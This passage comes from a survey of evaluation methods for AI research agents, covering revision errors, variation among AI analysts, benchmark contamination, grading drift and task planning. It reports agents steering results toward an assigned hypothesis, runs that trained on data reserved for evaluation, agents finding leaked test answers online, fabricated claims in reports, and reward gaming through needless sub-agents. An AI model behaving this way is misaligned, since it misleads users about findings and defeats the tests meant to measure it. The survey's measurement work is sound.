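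Agents made the requested change more than 90% of the time in most conditions, but they also damaged other parts of the report. Some criteria that a draft had at least partly met lost marks after the revision. The share that did, called the break rate, averaged 31% after requests about content and 21% after requests about formatting, which shouldn't have affected the content. On the *ResearchRubrics* tasks, OpenAI's agent covered 62.3% of the rubric in its first drafts and 6.6 percentage points less after it was asked to fill one gap.

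When told to reflect and revise, Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. It also undid earlier corrections, and by the fourth version only 66% of the fixes users requested were still in place.

Chen and colleagues tried passing the revision to a separate model with a search tool. For OpenAI's agent, this reduced the break rate after content requests from 30% to 11%, but the share of cited claims that the sources supported fell by 30 percentage points instead of 22. Agents gained more coverage and had a lower break rate when they received several corrections in one request.

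The tests used small models, such as o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, and stronger models may do better. The break rate also counts drops from full to partial credit, so inconsistent marking by the LLM judge could explain some of the breaks. A user should still compare each new version with the last and check its citations again.

### One dataset, many analysts

Experiments with people suggest that the results of data analysis can vary even when everyone starts from the same numbers. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) describes a well-known experiment in which 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players. Twenty teams found significant evidence of bias and nine did not. In another, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their estimates ranged from clearly negative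 to clearly positive.

Language models show similar variation. Cui and Alexander had six models attempt a routine analysis of public appointments in New Brunswick, Canada, ten times for each combination of model, prompt style and temperature, for a total of 480 attempts. The models had to calculate how often departments reappointed people and whether that rate depended on the number of appointments. Attempts with the same settings produced regression slopes that differed in size and even in sign, although in most of them the relationship was not statistically significant. Most of the differences arose before the regression, from choices about sorting, missing values and which records to include. The models wrote their code without seeing its results, so an agent that could check its work might have been more consistent.

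Bertran and colleagues ran agents almost 5,000 times on three datasets, including the one about referees. They used four models and specified in advance the quantity every agent had to estimate. A separate model audited each run and rejected a third of them for faults such as invented results. The remaining runs still led to different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis. The choice of model affected these conclusions, especially for the data on referees and from a trial of AI-assisted programming.

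Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, modelled their experiment on one in which 164 human teams studied financial markets. They gave 150 copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ten years of trading data for one American fund and asked, among other questions, how trading volume had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars typically found growth of 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found a decline of 4.6%. Both can be correct, because dollar volume can grow when the price rises, even if fewer shares are traded.

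The choice of method also differed by model. To test whether past price movements predict later ones, 87% of the Claude Sonnet agents used one family of measures, and all of the Claude Opus agents used another. In one respect the agents varied less than people, since all 150 fitted a trend line, whereas 58% of the human teams had calculated relative changes. The wording of the agents' instructions may have encouraged the trend line.

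The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents. Many changed their measure, but their results stayed about as far apart as before. After they saw the five top-rated reports, the spread of results fell by 80–99% among agents that settled on the same family of measures. Much of this was imitation, as on trading volume, where 87% of the agents using dollars switched to shares and 68% of those using shares switched to dollars. Agreement between agents that have seen each other's work is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

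### Does an assigned belief change the result?

In several of these experiments, researchers told agents what to believe before showing them the data, and the results conflict. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) used the immigration data from the study of 73 teams. They ran Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex 20 times each with neutral instructions, then repeated the runs with a prompt saying that the analyst believed immigration reduces support for social policies. In a third set of runs, they instructed the agents to try defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

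Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, studied the same question about immigration and three other questions, using two opposing beliefs. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds, saw the results as it went, and chose one of the 100 models for its report.

| Study | Effect of a belief alone | Effect of an instruction to find support |
|---|---|---|
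| Bertran and colleagues | Modest change in verdicts | Support was 34 to 66 points higher under the most insistent prompt than under the sceptical one |
| Alizadeh and colleagues | No detectable change in average estimates; supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex | Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 18 of 20 for Claude Code and from 3 to 5 for Codex |
| Miao and colleagues | Reported estimates moved apart in line with the beliefs on all four questions | Not tested |

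Across the studies, openly asking an agent to support a claim was riskier than stating a belief. When that request flipped Claude Code's verdicts, its statistical estimates hardly changed, so an evaluation that checked only the estimates would have missed the flip. Under neutral instructions, Claude Code quoted a preset rule for what would count as support in 10 of its 20 conclusions, but it did so in only 2 when asked for support.

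The two studies disagree about whether a belief alone can change an agent's estimates, probably in part because they measured different things. Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, whereas Miao and colleagues looked at the single estimate each agent chose to report, which fitted the belief better than the final round's average did. But the choice of which estimate to report can't fully explain the disagreement. The averages under opposing beliefs were nearly identical in the first round and moved apart over the next nine, as agents saw results and decided what to try next. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative relationship. The one with anti-immigration views took it as evidence, while the other attributed it to differences between countries and added controls.

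One study also compared two opposing beliefs, which should produce a larger gap than the other study's comparison of one belief with a neutral prompt. The studies used different versions of Claude and Codex, and 20 runs are too few to rule out a small effect. A direct test would put the same agents through both procedures. For now, a belief in the prompt is a plausible source of bias wherever an agent reports one result out of many.

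Evidence is also divided on whether human analysts' beliefs are related to their results. Bertran and colleagues cite the original referee and immigration studies, which found little connection, but a later reanalysis of the immigration data did find one. Miao and colleagues found that the gap between AI agents with opposing beliefs was 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing beliefs. Agents with neutral instructions reached overall verdicts similar to those of people. Claude Code supported the hypothesis in 10% of its runs and Codex in 15%, compared with 8 of 72 human teams (11%).

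### Error or real uncertainty?

If a question has one right answer and two answers differ, at least one is wrong. Such errors are easy to see in simulated data. Liu (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, asked agents whether any of eight simulated series could help forecast an investment's returns. In 110 of the datasets, none could, but the agents still reported a successful forecasting model in 16–44% of them, compared with 8% for a conventional statistical test.

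Liu ran agents on some datasets three times. On datasets with nothing to find, all three verdicts agreed 80% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, and 85% and 70% of the time for two OpenAI models. When the verdicts disagreed, at least one was a false positive. Verdicts that agreed could still be wrong, because an agent can make the same mistake three times.

Clearer instructions reduced the errors. Liu told agents to report success only if their result would pass a 5% significance test that allowed for everything they had tried. Opus's false positive rate fell from 34% to 3%, but the rate at which it found a real, weak signal also fell, from 74% to 45%. In a separate set of simulations, a single sentence about earlier research also had a large effect. Opus reported success 61% of the time when the prompt said earlier research had found a signal and 32% when it said a signal was very unlikely.

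Variation shows real uncertainty when it comes from choices that a competent analyst could defend. A good way to check is to hold the choice fixed and see whether the spread shrinks. In Gao and Xiao's experiment, the middle half of all estimates for trading volume spanned 10.7 percentage points, but among agents that used the same measure, it spanned at most a quarter of a point. The question hadn't specified a measure, and the agents applied each one consistently. If the spread had stayed wide among agents using the same measure, careless execution would have been a more likely cause. The New Brunswick analysis had variation from both mistakes and defensible choices. Leaving out a data file was a mistake, but the order of records with the same date was a defensible choice because the instructions didn't specify it.

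Miao and colleagues judge a published finding by comparing it with the results of other defensible analyses. They collected 4,392 analyses of the immigration question that had passed an AI review. Their m-value is twice the share of these analyses whose estimates are at least as extreme as the finding, in the same direction. If that share is 1.5%, m = 0.03. A small m-value means few other reasonable analyses would have given such a strong result. The middle 95% of the estimates spanned a range 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's own 95% confidence interval, so the interval from a single analysis greatly understated the uncertainty.

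This method depends on the agents exploring the real range of options. If they all overlook a method that people use, as the 150 finance agents did, the spread of results will be too narrow. The reviews aren't decisive either. Human experts judged 40 of the agents' chosen analyses, with three experts for each. In 31 of the 40, a majority of the three found no major error.

### How many runs are enough?

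The answer depends on how much an agent varies and how small a difference matters. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use a standard approximation. If sd is the standard deviation between runs and gap is the true difference between two agents, then

runs needed for each agent = 16 × sd² / gap².

Suppose two agents answer the same 100 questions, and each agent's score has a standard deviation of four points from pass to pass. For an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gap at the 5% significance level, each agent needs 16 × 4²/5², or about 11 passes. A two-point gap requires 64 passes each. Halving the gap quadruples the number of passes needed.

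Telling two agents apart reliably can take dozens of runs. For the set of coding tasks in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka report that detecting a two-point difference takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark, and a one-point difference about 36. In their own experiment with flight data, they ran three coding agents 52 times on each of two language models. Differences between runs of the same agent were larger than differences between the agents' averages. When they compared two agents using three runs of each, the weaker one came out ahead 28–44% of the time. Separating the agents reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

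Users who only want one good result need fewer runs, provided they can score the results. Keeping the best of three flight programs clearly improved on a single attempt. But ten of the 312 runs broke the rules, for instance by training on data reserved for evaluation, and these included the seven highest-scoring runs. The researchers therefore rejected the rule-breaking programs before picking the best.

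## How does access to data change what a test measures?

Repeated runs give a reliable average only for the documents and tools the agent had. The same agent may score differently with another search engine or set of documents. Evaluators can let agents search the live web, give them a frozen corpus (a fixed collection of documents that every agent searches), or use private or subscription material.

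### The live web, frozen corpora and private material

| Setting | What it makes realistic | What it makes repeatable | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | Current facts, unreliable pages and ordinary search engines | Very little, because pages and search rankings keep changing | Whether a good score came from the model, its search engine or a leaked answer |
| Frozen corpus | Reading and combining many documents | The documents, and the search results if the search program is fixed too | How the agent copes with blocked pages, recent news and missing evidence |
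| Private or subscription material | Professional work with internal files or paid databases | The documents, if their owner keeps a fixed version | How well the agent finds sources for itself, and often the evidence that outsiders need to check the result |

A test of current knowledge needs the live web. Wang and colleagues, for example, designed the tasks in *LiveResearchBench* to require up-to-date information, which a collection saved a year ago can't contain. But agents tested on different days see different pages, and nobody can rerun the test under the original conditions.

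A frozen corpus allows a more controlled comparison. Turali, Rajesh and colleagues (2026), in *PANINI-DR*, compared their own harness with seven others on three benchmarks, including BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with fixed documents. Every harness used the same language model and the same corpora, so neither can explain the differences in score. (Their own harness had the highest average.)

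A frozen corpus removes some of the difficulty of real research, because its makers usually ensure that it contains the evidence for every answer. On the web, an agent also has to recognise when the information isn't there. *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) tests this on live pages by including some questions whose correct answer is "not available". An agent that gives a precise figure for one of them scores zero. For general reports, the loss of realism may be small. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) found that reports based on its fixed collection of public web pages were about as good as reports based on commercial search. That result is a less reliable guide when a task depends on a fact that appears on only one page.

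Much professional research uses material that isn't on the open web. Lawyers use subscription databases, and investigators often work from confidential documents. Evaluators can imitate this by supplying the files, but then agents don't have to find them. In *VADE* (2026), agents research finance questions with web search, a document reader and a search tool for EDGAR, the US database of company filings. For legal questions, they get only local files. A model's finance score therefore reflects both searching and analysis, while its legal score doesn't depend on web search.

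### Comparing models or comparing access?

Suppose two agents run on the same model, and 20 of 100 test questions depend on articles behind a paywall. Both agents answer 80% of questions correctly when they can read the source. The agent with a subscription scores 80. The other gets 64 of the 80 open questions right and none of the rest, so it scores 64. A reader who sees only the totals might conclude that the second agent reasons less well. Websites that block automated visitors can have the same effect, especially if they allow one company's agent and block another's.

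Search engines differ too. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a test by a company that gives developers access to many firms' models and search tools, asks agents to fill in tables, such as all launches of a rocket family with their dates and outcomes. With a single round of searching, GPT-5.6 Sol had an F1 score of 79.8% for table items on Perplexity's search engine and 68.2% on Exa's. With up to 25 rounds, the gap was smaller:

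| Model, up to 25 rounds | With Perplexity search | With Exa search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.1% | 74.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol leads DeepSeek by 6.9 points when both use Perplexity and by 2.9 when both use Exa. If GPT-5.6 Sol had used Exa and DeepSeek had used Perplexity, the lead would have been only 0.3 points. Some of OpenRouter's runs covered 100 questions and others 200, so the choice of questions may explain part of the difference between engines. The models also received only excerpts from search results and couldn't open the pages, which may have made the search engine matter more than it does in ordinary use.

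Unequal harness settings can mislead in the same way. *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 77 everyday tasks, such as planning a trip or choosing a product. With GPT-6 Sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex harness passed 30 tasks and another harness, Qwen Code, passed 25. But Codex ran on a high reasoning setting and Qwen Code on a medium one. On the medium setting, Codex passed 22.

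*DeepWeb-Bench* avoids much of this problem by giving every agent the same three tools for searching, opening pages and downloading PDFs, and the same limits of 200 tool calls and 30 minutes per task. It also switches off any search tool built into the agent's software. This makes the comparison of models fairer, but it doesn't test the products people use, whose search tools may be a large part of their value. *DRBench Pro* (2026) reports separately on finished research products, models with their makers' own search, and models in a local research framework. One model, Qwen3.8 Max, appears both with its maker's search and in the local framework, which gives some idea of how much the set-up contributes.

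### Finding the answers online

Search-time contamination occurs when an agent finds the test questions or their answers online while taking the test. *Information-Seeking Agents in the Wild* (Dammu, 2026) treats it as separate from memorisation during training, and a test can suffer from both. A test without search tools, like the one in *LiveBrowseComp*, can reveal memorisation but not search-time contamination.

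Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaks on six medical benchmarks. They mainly tested Tongyi DeepResearch, an agent from Alibaba that makes its full trajectories available. They distinguished three levels of contamination and used a different method to detect each:

- **Benchmark metadata.** The search results include links to a benchmark or to a site likely to host one. A program compared every address with patterns for data repositories such as Hugging Face, exam-preparation sites such as Quizlet, and the names of known datasets.
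- **Question context.** The agent opens a page that contains the wording of the question, or the passage it came from, but not the answer. A program found the longest run of text that the page and the question had in common and divided its length by the length of the question.
- **Explicit answer.** The agent opens a page that contains both the question and its answer. An LLM judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, decided whether the page gave direct evidence for the answer.

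On one benchmark, the judge found 83.3% of the answer leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, people confirmed 94.85% of the leaks it reported.

Links to benchmark sites were common, but explicit answers usually weren't. The shares below come from the study's counts of questions.

| Benchmark | Questions with benchmark links | Questions with an explicit answer | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
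|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 74% | 24% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 30% | 8% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 32% | 3% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 32% | 3% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, 149 questions | 48% | 2% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 41% | 1% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

Finding an explicit answer strongly affected the agent's accuracy. On MedQA, its current answer was correct 8% of the time when it reached a page with the answer and 90% of the time one turn later. These figures exaggerate the jump because the study counted turns without an answer as wrong. Some sites listed the multiple-choice options in a different order, which misled the agent for a turn or two before it corrected itself. Finding benchmark links or question context didn't consistently help. On MedMCQA and MedQA, the agent did worse on questions where its searches had returned benchmark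 links.

### How much did leaks raise the scores?

The rise in a score depends on how many answers leak and how many of those questions the agent would have missed anyway. If L is the share of questions with a leaked answer, a the agent's accuracy on them and b the accuracy it would have had on them without the leak, then

inflation = L × (a − b).

Wang, Zhang and colleagues report score inflation of up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. But they found explicit answers for only 3 of its 149 questions, which would add at most two percentage points, even if the agent would otherwise have missed all three. The higher estimate appears to come from comparing the full score, 24.8%, with the 20.8% scored on questions without benchmark links. That comparison works only if both groups of questions are equally hard, and it counts links as inflating the score even when they didn't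 lead to an answer.

On MedMCQA, the leaks probably mattered more. The agent was right on about 95% of the questions with leaked answers. If it would have scored 85% on those questions without the leaks, as it did on the rest, the leaks added about 2.5 points. If it would have scored only as well as it did without web search, they added 5.4. Either way, the leaks account for less than half of the 15 points that web search added.

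A high leakage rate can also have little effect on the score. For 60 of 100 MedQA questions, Google's Gemini Deep Research visited a page with both the question and the answer. Its accuracy was already 97% without web search, so leaks had little room to improve it, and with web search it was 99%. The larger problem is that its answers to those 60 questions are almost no evidence of whether it can do medical research.

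Whether a page counts as a leak can depend on the purpose of the test. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same MedQA questions but a leak rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles. Finding the article that answers the question spoils a test of reasoning, but it would be a success in real research.

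All six main benchmarks were medical, and several use exam questions that many websites copy, so leaks may be less common in other fields.

### Preventing and detecting leaks

The easiest precaution is a blocklist of sites that agents may not open, but it covers only the sites somebody thought of. In one trajectory from the contamination study, Tongyi found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site that a block on Hugging Face alone would have missed. Longer lists also remove legitimate sources. GitHub, for example, hosts software documentation and research data as well as benchmarks.

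Auditing the logs can catch leaks that the list missed. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can answer questions from an archive of scanned financial records, but its agents could also reach the web. An audit found 13 correct attempts in which the agent took its figures from a statute, another copy of a volume or the benchmark's own materials. The paper counted these as failures, which may be too strict if the agent could also have found the figures in the archive. Four other correct answers, all from Grok, contained figures that didn't appear in any tool result. The paper still counted them as correct because the grader checks only the final number. Commercial agents are harder to audit because they often provide a report and a list of URLs but not the full trajectory.

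New questions help until they circulate online. Dammu generates them from a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. A language model writes questions about a small part of the graph, and several LLM judges check that the facts support the answers. The same part of the graph can produce many questions, so an evaluator can replace the old ones without changing the subject. The new set may still be harder or easier than the old one, so evaluators should run some earlier agents on both sets before comparing scores between them.

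Withholding the answers works only if they aren't already published elsewhere, so it wouldn't protect questions copied from a medical exam, for example. Withholding them also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in the reference answers or the grader, like the ones Anthropic found when testing Claude Opus 4.5. *TreasuryQA Bench* has a partial alternative, because some of its answers have to be calculated and don't appear in any document. An agent can't copy these answers from the archive, but it might know them from training or find them in the benchmark's own files.

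Wang, Zhang and colleagues recommend making all agents search the same isolated collection. This blocks leaks from the rest of the web, but Valyu's results show that even a restricted collection can leak if the questions come from it. For tests that need the live web, the best combination is probably new questions, answers that require a calculation and an audit of the logs. Reporting the score with and without the leaked questions would also show how much the leaks affected it.

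### How answers go out of date

A correct answer can become wrong when the facts change, or lose its support when the cited page changes or disappears. One OpenRouter task asks for clinics near Fresno, California, that were open in 2024, including their Saturday hours. The agent gave Saturday hours for a clinic that the reference answer marks as closed on Saturdays. The agent may have misread a page, or the clinic may have changed its hours since 2024. A grader with a fixed reference answer records the same error in either case.

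*EverydayBench* has no fixed reference answers. If the task is to find a bag under $75 for a day's hiking, it accepts any suitable product. The grader opens the pages the agent cites and checks whether they support its claims. If the bag's price rises to $80 before grading, the agent can lose marks for a recommendation that was correct when it made it.

Huang and colleagues measured this effect by grading the same outputs three times:

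| Time of grading | Average score |
|---|---|
| At first | 68.98% |
| After 20 days | 63.01% |
| After 30 days | 61.42% |

The 7.6-point drop in a month is too large for ordinary inconsistency in the judge to explain. Across five consecutive gradings of another set of outputs, the scores stayed within 0.8 points of each other.

The tasks themselves didn't seem to get harder. Three versions of Codex ran all the tasks twice, 30 days apart, and the researchers graded each set promptly. The second set of outputs showed no consistent decline, and the agents' ranking by average score stayed the same. On individual tasks, 87.4% of the comparisons between agents had the same result both times. Live tests can therefore give stable rankings if every agent runs and is graded at about the same time. If one agent's work is graded a month late, the delay may lower its score more than any difference in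 quality does.

Du and colleagues' *DeepResearch Bench* also fetches sources again to check citations, and so does Perplexity's *WANDR*, a benchmark for large collections of facts. The *WANDR* grader fetches each page an agent submits, merges different names for the same thing, removes duplicates and judges the rest. It fetches the pages through Perplexity's own service, and the software can test agents from six companies, including Perplexity. If a website admits another company's agent but refuses Perplexity's request, the grader may be unable to confirm a claim that the agent took correctly from the page. *EverydayBench* treats a claim as unverified, not false, when it can't open the page.

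Comparing an agent's claim with a copy of the page saved when the agent opened it would show whether the agent reported the page accurately. Comparing the claim with the live page shows whether it is still good enough to act on. A score that combines the two checks can't distinguish an agent's reporting error from a later change to the page, such as a new price.

### Can simulated search replace the live web?

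Searching the live web thousands of times is slow and expensive, so some developers train agents on a local collection of pages. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues built such collections for general web search, finance and science. An agent first explored a set of documents and wrote questions about them, each with a way to check the answer. The researchers then predicted what another agent would search for to answer them, fetched the matching web pages once and added them to the collection.

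They trained copies of a small open model in this simulated setting or on the live web, and tested them all on the live web:

| Training | Accuracy on the live web | Cost of search during training | Average wait for searches per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | – | – |
| Live web | 35.4% | $4,548 | 186 seconds |
| Simulation | 38.2% | $17.52 | 0.8 seconds |

In this experiment, agents trained in simulation did at least as well as agents trained live. Earlier studies had often found that agents trained on local collections did worse. The choice of pages may explain the difference, since adding pages that an agent was likely to search for gave better results than using a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

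The experiment shows that skills learned in simulation can carry over to live search, but not that scores on a simulated test predict scores on the live web, because a setting can be good for training but poor for testing. For example, training with a weaker search engine made agents search more persistently and raised their accuracy on the live web. In a test, the same weak engine might rank persistent agents above ones that do better with ordinary search. To check whether simulated scores predict live ones, researchers would need to test a varied group of agents in both settings and compare the rankings and score gaps.

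### What an evaluation must disclose about access

- **Dates:** when each agent ran and when the grader marked its work. *DRBench Pro* lists the dates for every agent it tested. It collected reports from finished research products on 21–24 July 2026 and from the other systems on 12–14 August.
- **Tools:** which search engine and other tools each agent had, whether its built-in search was on, and whether all agents had the same limits.
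- **Documents:** which version of a frozen corpus the agents searched, how its makers chose the documents, and whether it contains evidence for every answer.
- **Restrictions:** which subscriptions and logins each agent had, which sites the evaluators blocked, and how many pages each agent tried and failed to open.
- **Leaks:** how the evaluators looked for leaked questions and answers, how many they found, and what the scores are without them.
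- **Grading:** whether the grader used saved pages or fetched them again, which service it used, and how it treated pages it couldn't open.
- **Withheld material:** which questions, answers or documents the public can't see, and whether anyone independent has checked them.

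## How is the splitting of a task into steps evaluated?

Two agents with the same documents can still get different results because they divide the work differently. Sometimes a person does the dividing, for example by asking for a list of studies in one prompt, the data from each study in a second and a summary in a third. To find out whether this helps, an evaluator can run the separate prompts and one combined prompt on the same tasks. (The section on systematic reviews covers a comparison of this kind, involving a system called ReviewPilot.)

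An agent can also split a task itself. It may list sub-questions before searching, or hand parts of the work to sub-agents, which are other model instances with their own instructions and memory. The agent's plan usually appears in its trajectory, so evaluators can score the plan directly.

### Three ways to split one question

The Formula One question from the first section asks how many points drivers older than 28 scored at the race after Kimi Räikkönen's "leave me alone" remark. A good plan has five sub-questions, in which #1 stands for the answer to the first, and so on:

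1. At which race did Räikkönen make the remark?
2. Which race came after #1?
3. Which drivers scored points at #2, and how many did each score?
4. Which of the drivers in #3 were older than 28?
5. What do the points of the drivers in #4 add up to?

If a plan leaves out the fourth sub-question, the agent doesn't check the drivers' ages and adds up all 101 points from the race instead of the correct 46. Another plan has all five sub-questions plus two more, about who finished in the top ten and how many points the winner scored. The results page for the third sub-question already answers both.

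Chen, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Searcher*, score plans against a plan written by a person. Their program pairs sub-questions that are close in meaning, using each one only once. If M is the number of pairs, P the number of sub-questions in the agent's plan and G the number in the reference plan, then

plan score = 2M / (P + G).

| Plan | Needed parts covered | Sub-questions that were needed | Plan score | Answer |
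|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 | 46 |
| Omits the ages | 4 of 5 | 4 of 4 | 0.89 | 101 |
| Repeats the results | 5 of 5 | 5 of 7 | 0.83 | 46 |

If coverage and redundancy are combined into one score, a plan that leads to the wrong answer can score higher than one that wastes two searches, so it is better to report the two measures separately.

The plan score also doesn't depend on the order of the sub-questions. A plan that looked up the drivers' ages before finding out who they were would get full marks if it contained the same five sub-questions. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of the field, warns that agents that write all their sub-questions in one pass often overlook such dependencies and end up with questions they can't answer. *Tool-Aware Planning in Contact Center AI* (2026) uses separate LLM judge prompts for dependence and redundancy. With the dependence prompt,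 the judge checks whether each step lists the earlier steps it relies on and has a placeholder for their results.

### Do better plans lead to better answers?

In *D²Plan*, Luo, Wu and Feng (2026) trained small search agents to write a plan and revise it when searches failed. They tested the agents on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each combine two to four simpler ones. The smaller agent answered 33.1% correctly with planning and 28.1% without it. MuSiQue supplies the intermediate answers, so the researchers also counted how many appeared in the retrieved passages. Before its final stage of training, the agent found an average of 1.44 intermediate answers per question when it could revise its plan, 1.22 with a fixed plan and 1.11 with no plan.

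Planning can also produce useless sub-questions. One version of the agent, asked to find the headquarters of Ulrich Walter's employer, included the sub-question "Who is Ulrich Walter?" This version was trained without a reward for writing the expected number of sub-questions. It wrote redundant ones for 25 of 600 sampled questions, compared with 5 for the version trained with the reward.

The version with the reward was also more accurate, by 4.7 percentage points on two-part questions and about one point on longer ones. But redundancy can't fully explain the difference. On three-part questions, the version without the reward wrote 2.98 sub-questions on average, while the version with it wrote only 2.70. On four-part questions, both wrote too few.

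A model that plans badly may be more accurate without a plan. When Chen and colleagues added a planning step to an untrained 3-billion-parameter model, its average accuracy fell from 13.4% to 12.6%, while a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 27.6% to 30.4%. Training the planners with the plan score as a reward raised their accuracy to 18.1% and 33.8%, respectively.

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ADRA-Bank* that planning is the main weakness of language models in academic research. Experts wrote plans of five to ten steps based on the outlines of 200 papers, and GPT-4o compared the models' plans with the experts' plans. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an average F1 score of only 28.3.

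Their benchmark can also give a model the expert's plan, to separate planning failures from later ones. Google's research agent scored 47.8 for the content of its reports when it did all the work itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56.4 when it received both the expert's plan and the right sources. Because it received both, this comparison doesn't show how much the better plan helped.

In the search agents Luo and colleagues examined, planning caused fewer failures than handling evidence did. About 29% of failures began with a wrong or missing query. Another 63% began with irrelevant passages, which the agents either mistook for evidence or failed to replace with better ones.

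### Is delegation useful?

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained agents to decide when to launch sub-agents. Their reward for an agent can include a bonus for delegating well:

reward = success on its own task + λ × share of its sub-agents that succeed,

where λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ at 0.4, an agent that solves its task and has three of its four sub-agents succeed gets 1 + 0.4 × 0.75, or 1.3.

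They also tried rewarding the number of sub-agents that succeeded instead of the share. In a crafting game, agents then launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary tasks, and their success rate eventually collapsed. Rewarding the share prevented this. However, neither measure proves that the delegation was useful, because a sub-agent can succeed at an unnecessary task.

A more direct test is whether agents that can delegate solve more tasks. On 50 difficult research questions, an agent with sub-agents answered 40% correctly, compared with 24% for one working alone. On the questions both got right, the agent with sub-agents took 18 times as long and used an average of 121 steps instead of 5. Most sub-questions depended on earlier answers, so only 1.6% of its delegated tasks ran at the same time as others. In the crafting game, 84% did, and delegation made the hardest tasks 2.5 times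 faster. Some of the gain in accuracy may come from doing more work, so the section on compute limits covers comparisons with equal budgets.

### Do the agent's findings reach its report?

An agent can split a task well and find what it needs, but then leave it out of the report. *MiroEval* uses an LLM judge to compare the main findings in the trajectory with those in the report. The judge scores how fully the report covers what the agent found, how well the report's conclusions trace back to the trajectory, and whether the agent dealt with conflicts between sources. The alignment score is the average of the three.

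The judge also rates the research itself on five qualities: breadth, depth, refinement of earlier conclusions, critical thinking and efficiency. An agent loses marks for efficiency if it repeats searches, goes in circles or retrieves material it never uses. The overall process score is

process = α × research quality + (1 − α) × alignment,

and the published results fit α = 0.5. These are some of the scores on the 70 text-only tasks:

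| System | Breadth | Depth | Efficiency | Findings that reach the report | Conclusions traceable to the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiroThinker-H1 | 74.9 | 64.9 | 71.0 | 87.0 | 63.3 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 77.4 | 67.3 | 63.7 | 83.6 | 59.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 Research | 79.1 | 58.8 | 62.2 | 81.0 | 47.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus Deep Research | 74.4 | 64.1 | 63.2 | 59.6 | 39.7 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 59.3 | 41.6 | 53.3 | 65.7 | 36.8 |

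Claude searched the most widely of the 13 systems but was weaker on depth. Every system scored about 20 to 34 points higher on including its findings in the report than on writing a report whose content could be traced to those findings. The untraceable material may come from the model's memory, come from steps the product didn't log, or be made up, and the scores don't show which.

The systems' rankings are more reliable than their scores. When the MiroMind team used Gemini as the judge instead of GPT, overall scores rose by 13 to 17 points, but the order of the systems stayed the same. The method also requires access to the trajectory, so it can't assess a product that hides its intermediate work.

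### Ten steps at 95% each

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent has a 95% chance of getting each one right. If errors are independent and the agent never corrects them, the chance that all ten steps are right is

0.95^10 = 0.599, or about 60%.

Real agents correct some of their errors. If this agent corrected half of them, each step would have a 97.5% chance of ending up right, and the chance that all ten would be right would rise to 78%.

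Errors tend to occur together, because a wrong answer early on can spoil the steps that depend on it. If each step of a ten-step task is correct in 95% of runs, the chance of a run with no errors could be anywhere from 50%, if no run contains more than one error, to 95%, if the same 5% of runs contain all the errors.

An agent can often succeed without getting every step right. Yu and colleagues counted technical errors in the trajectories of MiroThinker-30B, such as typing a web address into a search box or looking for a preprint on Wikipedia. On GAIA, 27.9% of its steps were free of such errors, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly. On BrowseComp, 75.1% of its steps were error-free, but it answered only 17% correctly. The agent could usually recover from a failed tool call by trying something else, but finding the right page on BrowseComp was harder.

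An agent that revises its plan may still fail to answer the question. When Luo and colleagues' agent revised its plan after repeated failed searches, its next query found useful evidence 47% of the time, but the agent answered only 18% of those questions correctly.

### Hallucination across the trajectory

In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026) checked whole trajectories for hallucination to see how errors build up. They define hallucination broadly to include ignoring evidence or part of the request. They reconstructed each agent's work from what its website displayed, then split it into individual claims and actions. As a stress test, they used 100 tasks, 75 chosen because two other agents had hallucinated heavily on them and 25 altered so that they had no answer.

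| Problem | What the study measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Claims that no retrieved source supports | 10% (Perplexity) | 15% (Grok) |
| Misattribution | Claims that cite the wrong retrieved source | 7% (OpenAI) | 21% (Salesforce) |
| Neglected conditions | Parts of the request that no action addressed | 4% (OpenAI) | 28% (Salesforce) |
| Straying from the request | Planned actions that misread what the user wanted | 0.4% (Gemini) | 4% (OpenAI) |
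| Propagation | Planned actions based on an earlier hallucination | 0.2% (Perplexity) | 1.8% (Qwen) |
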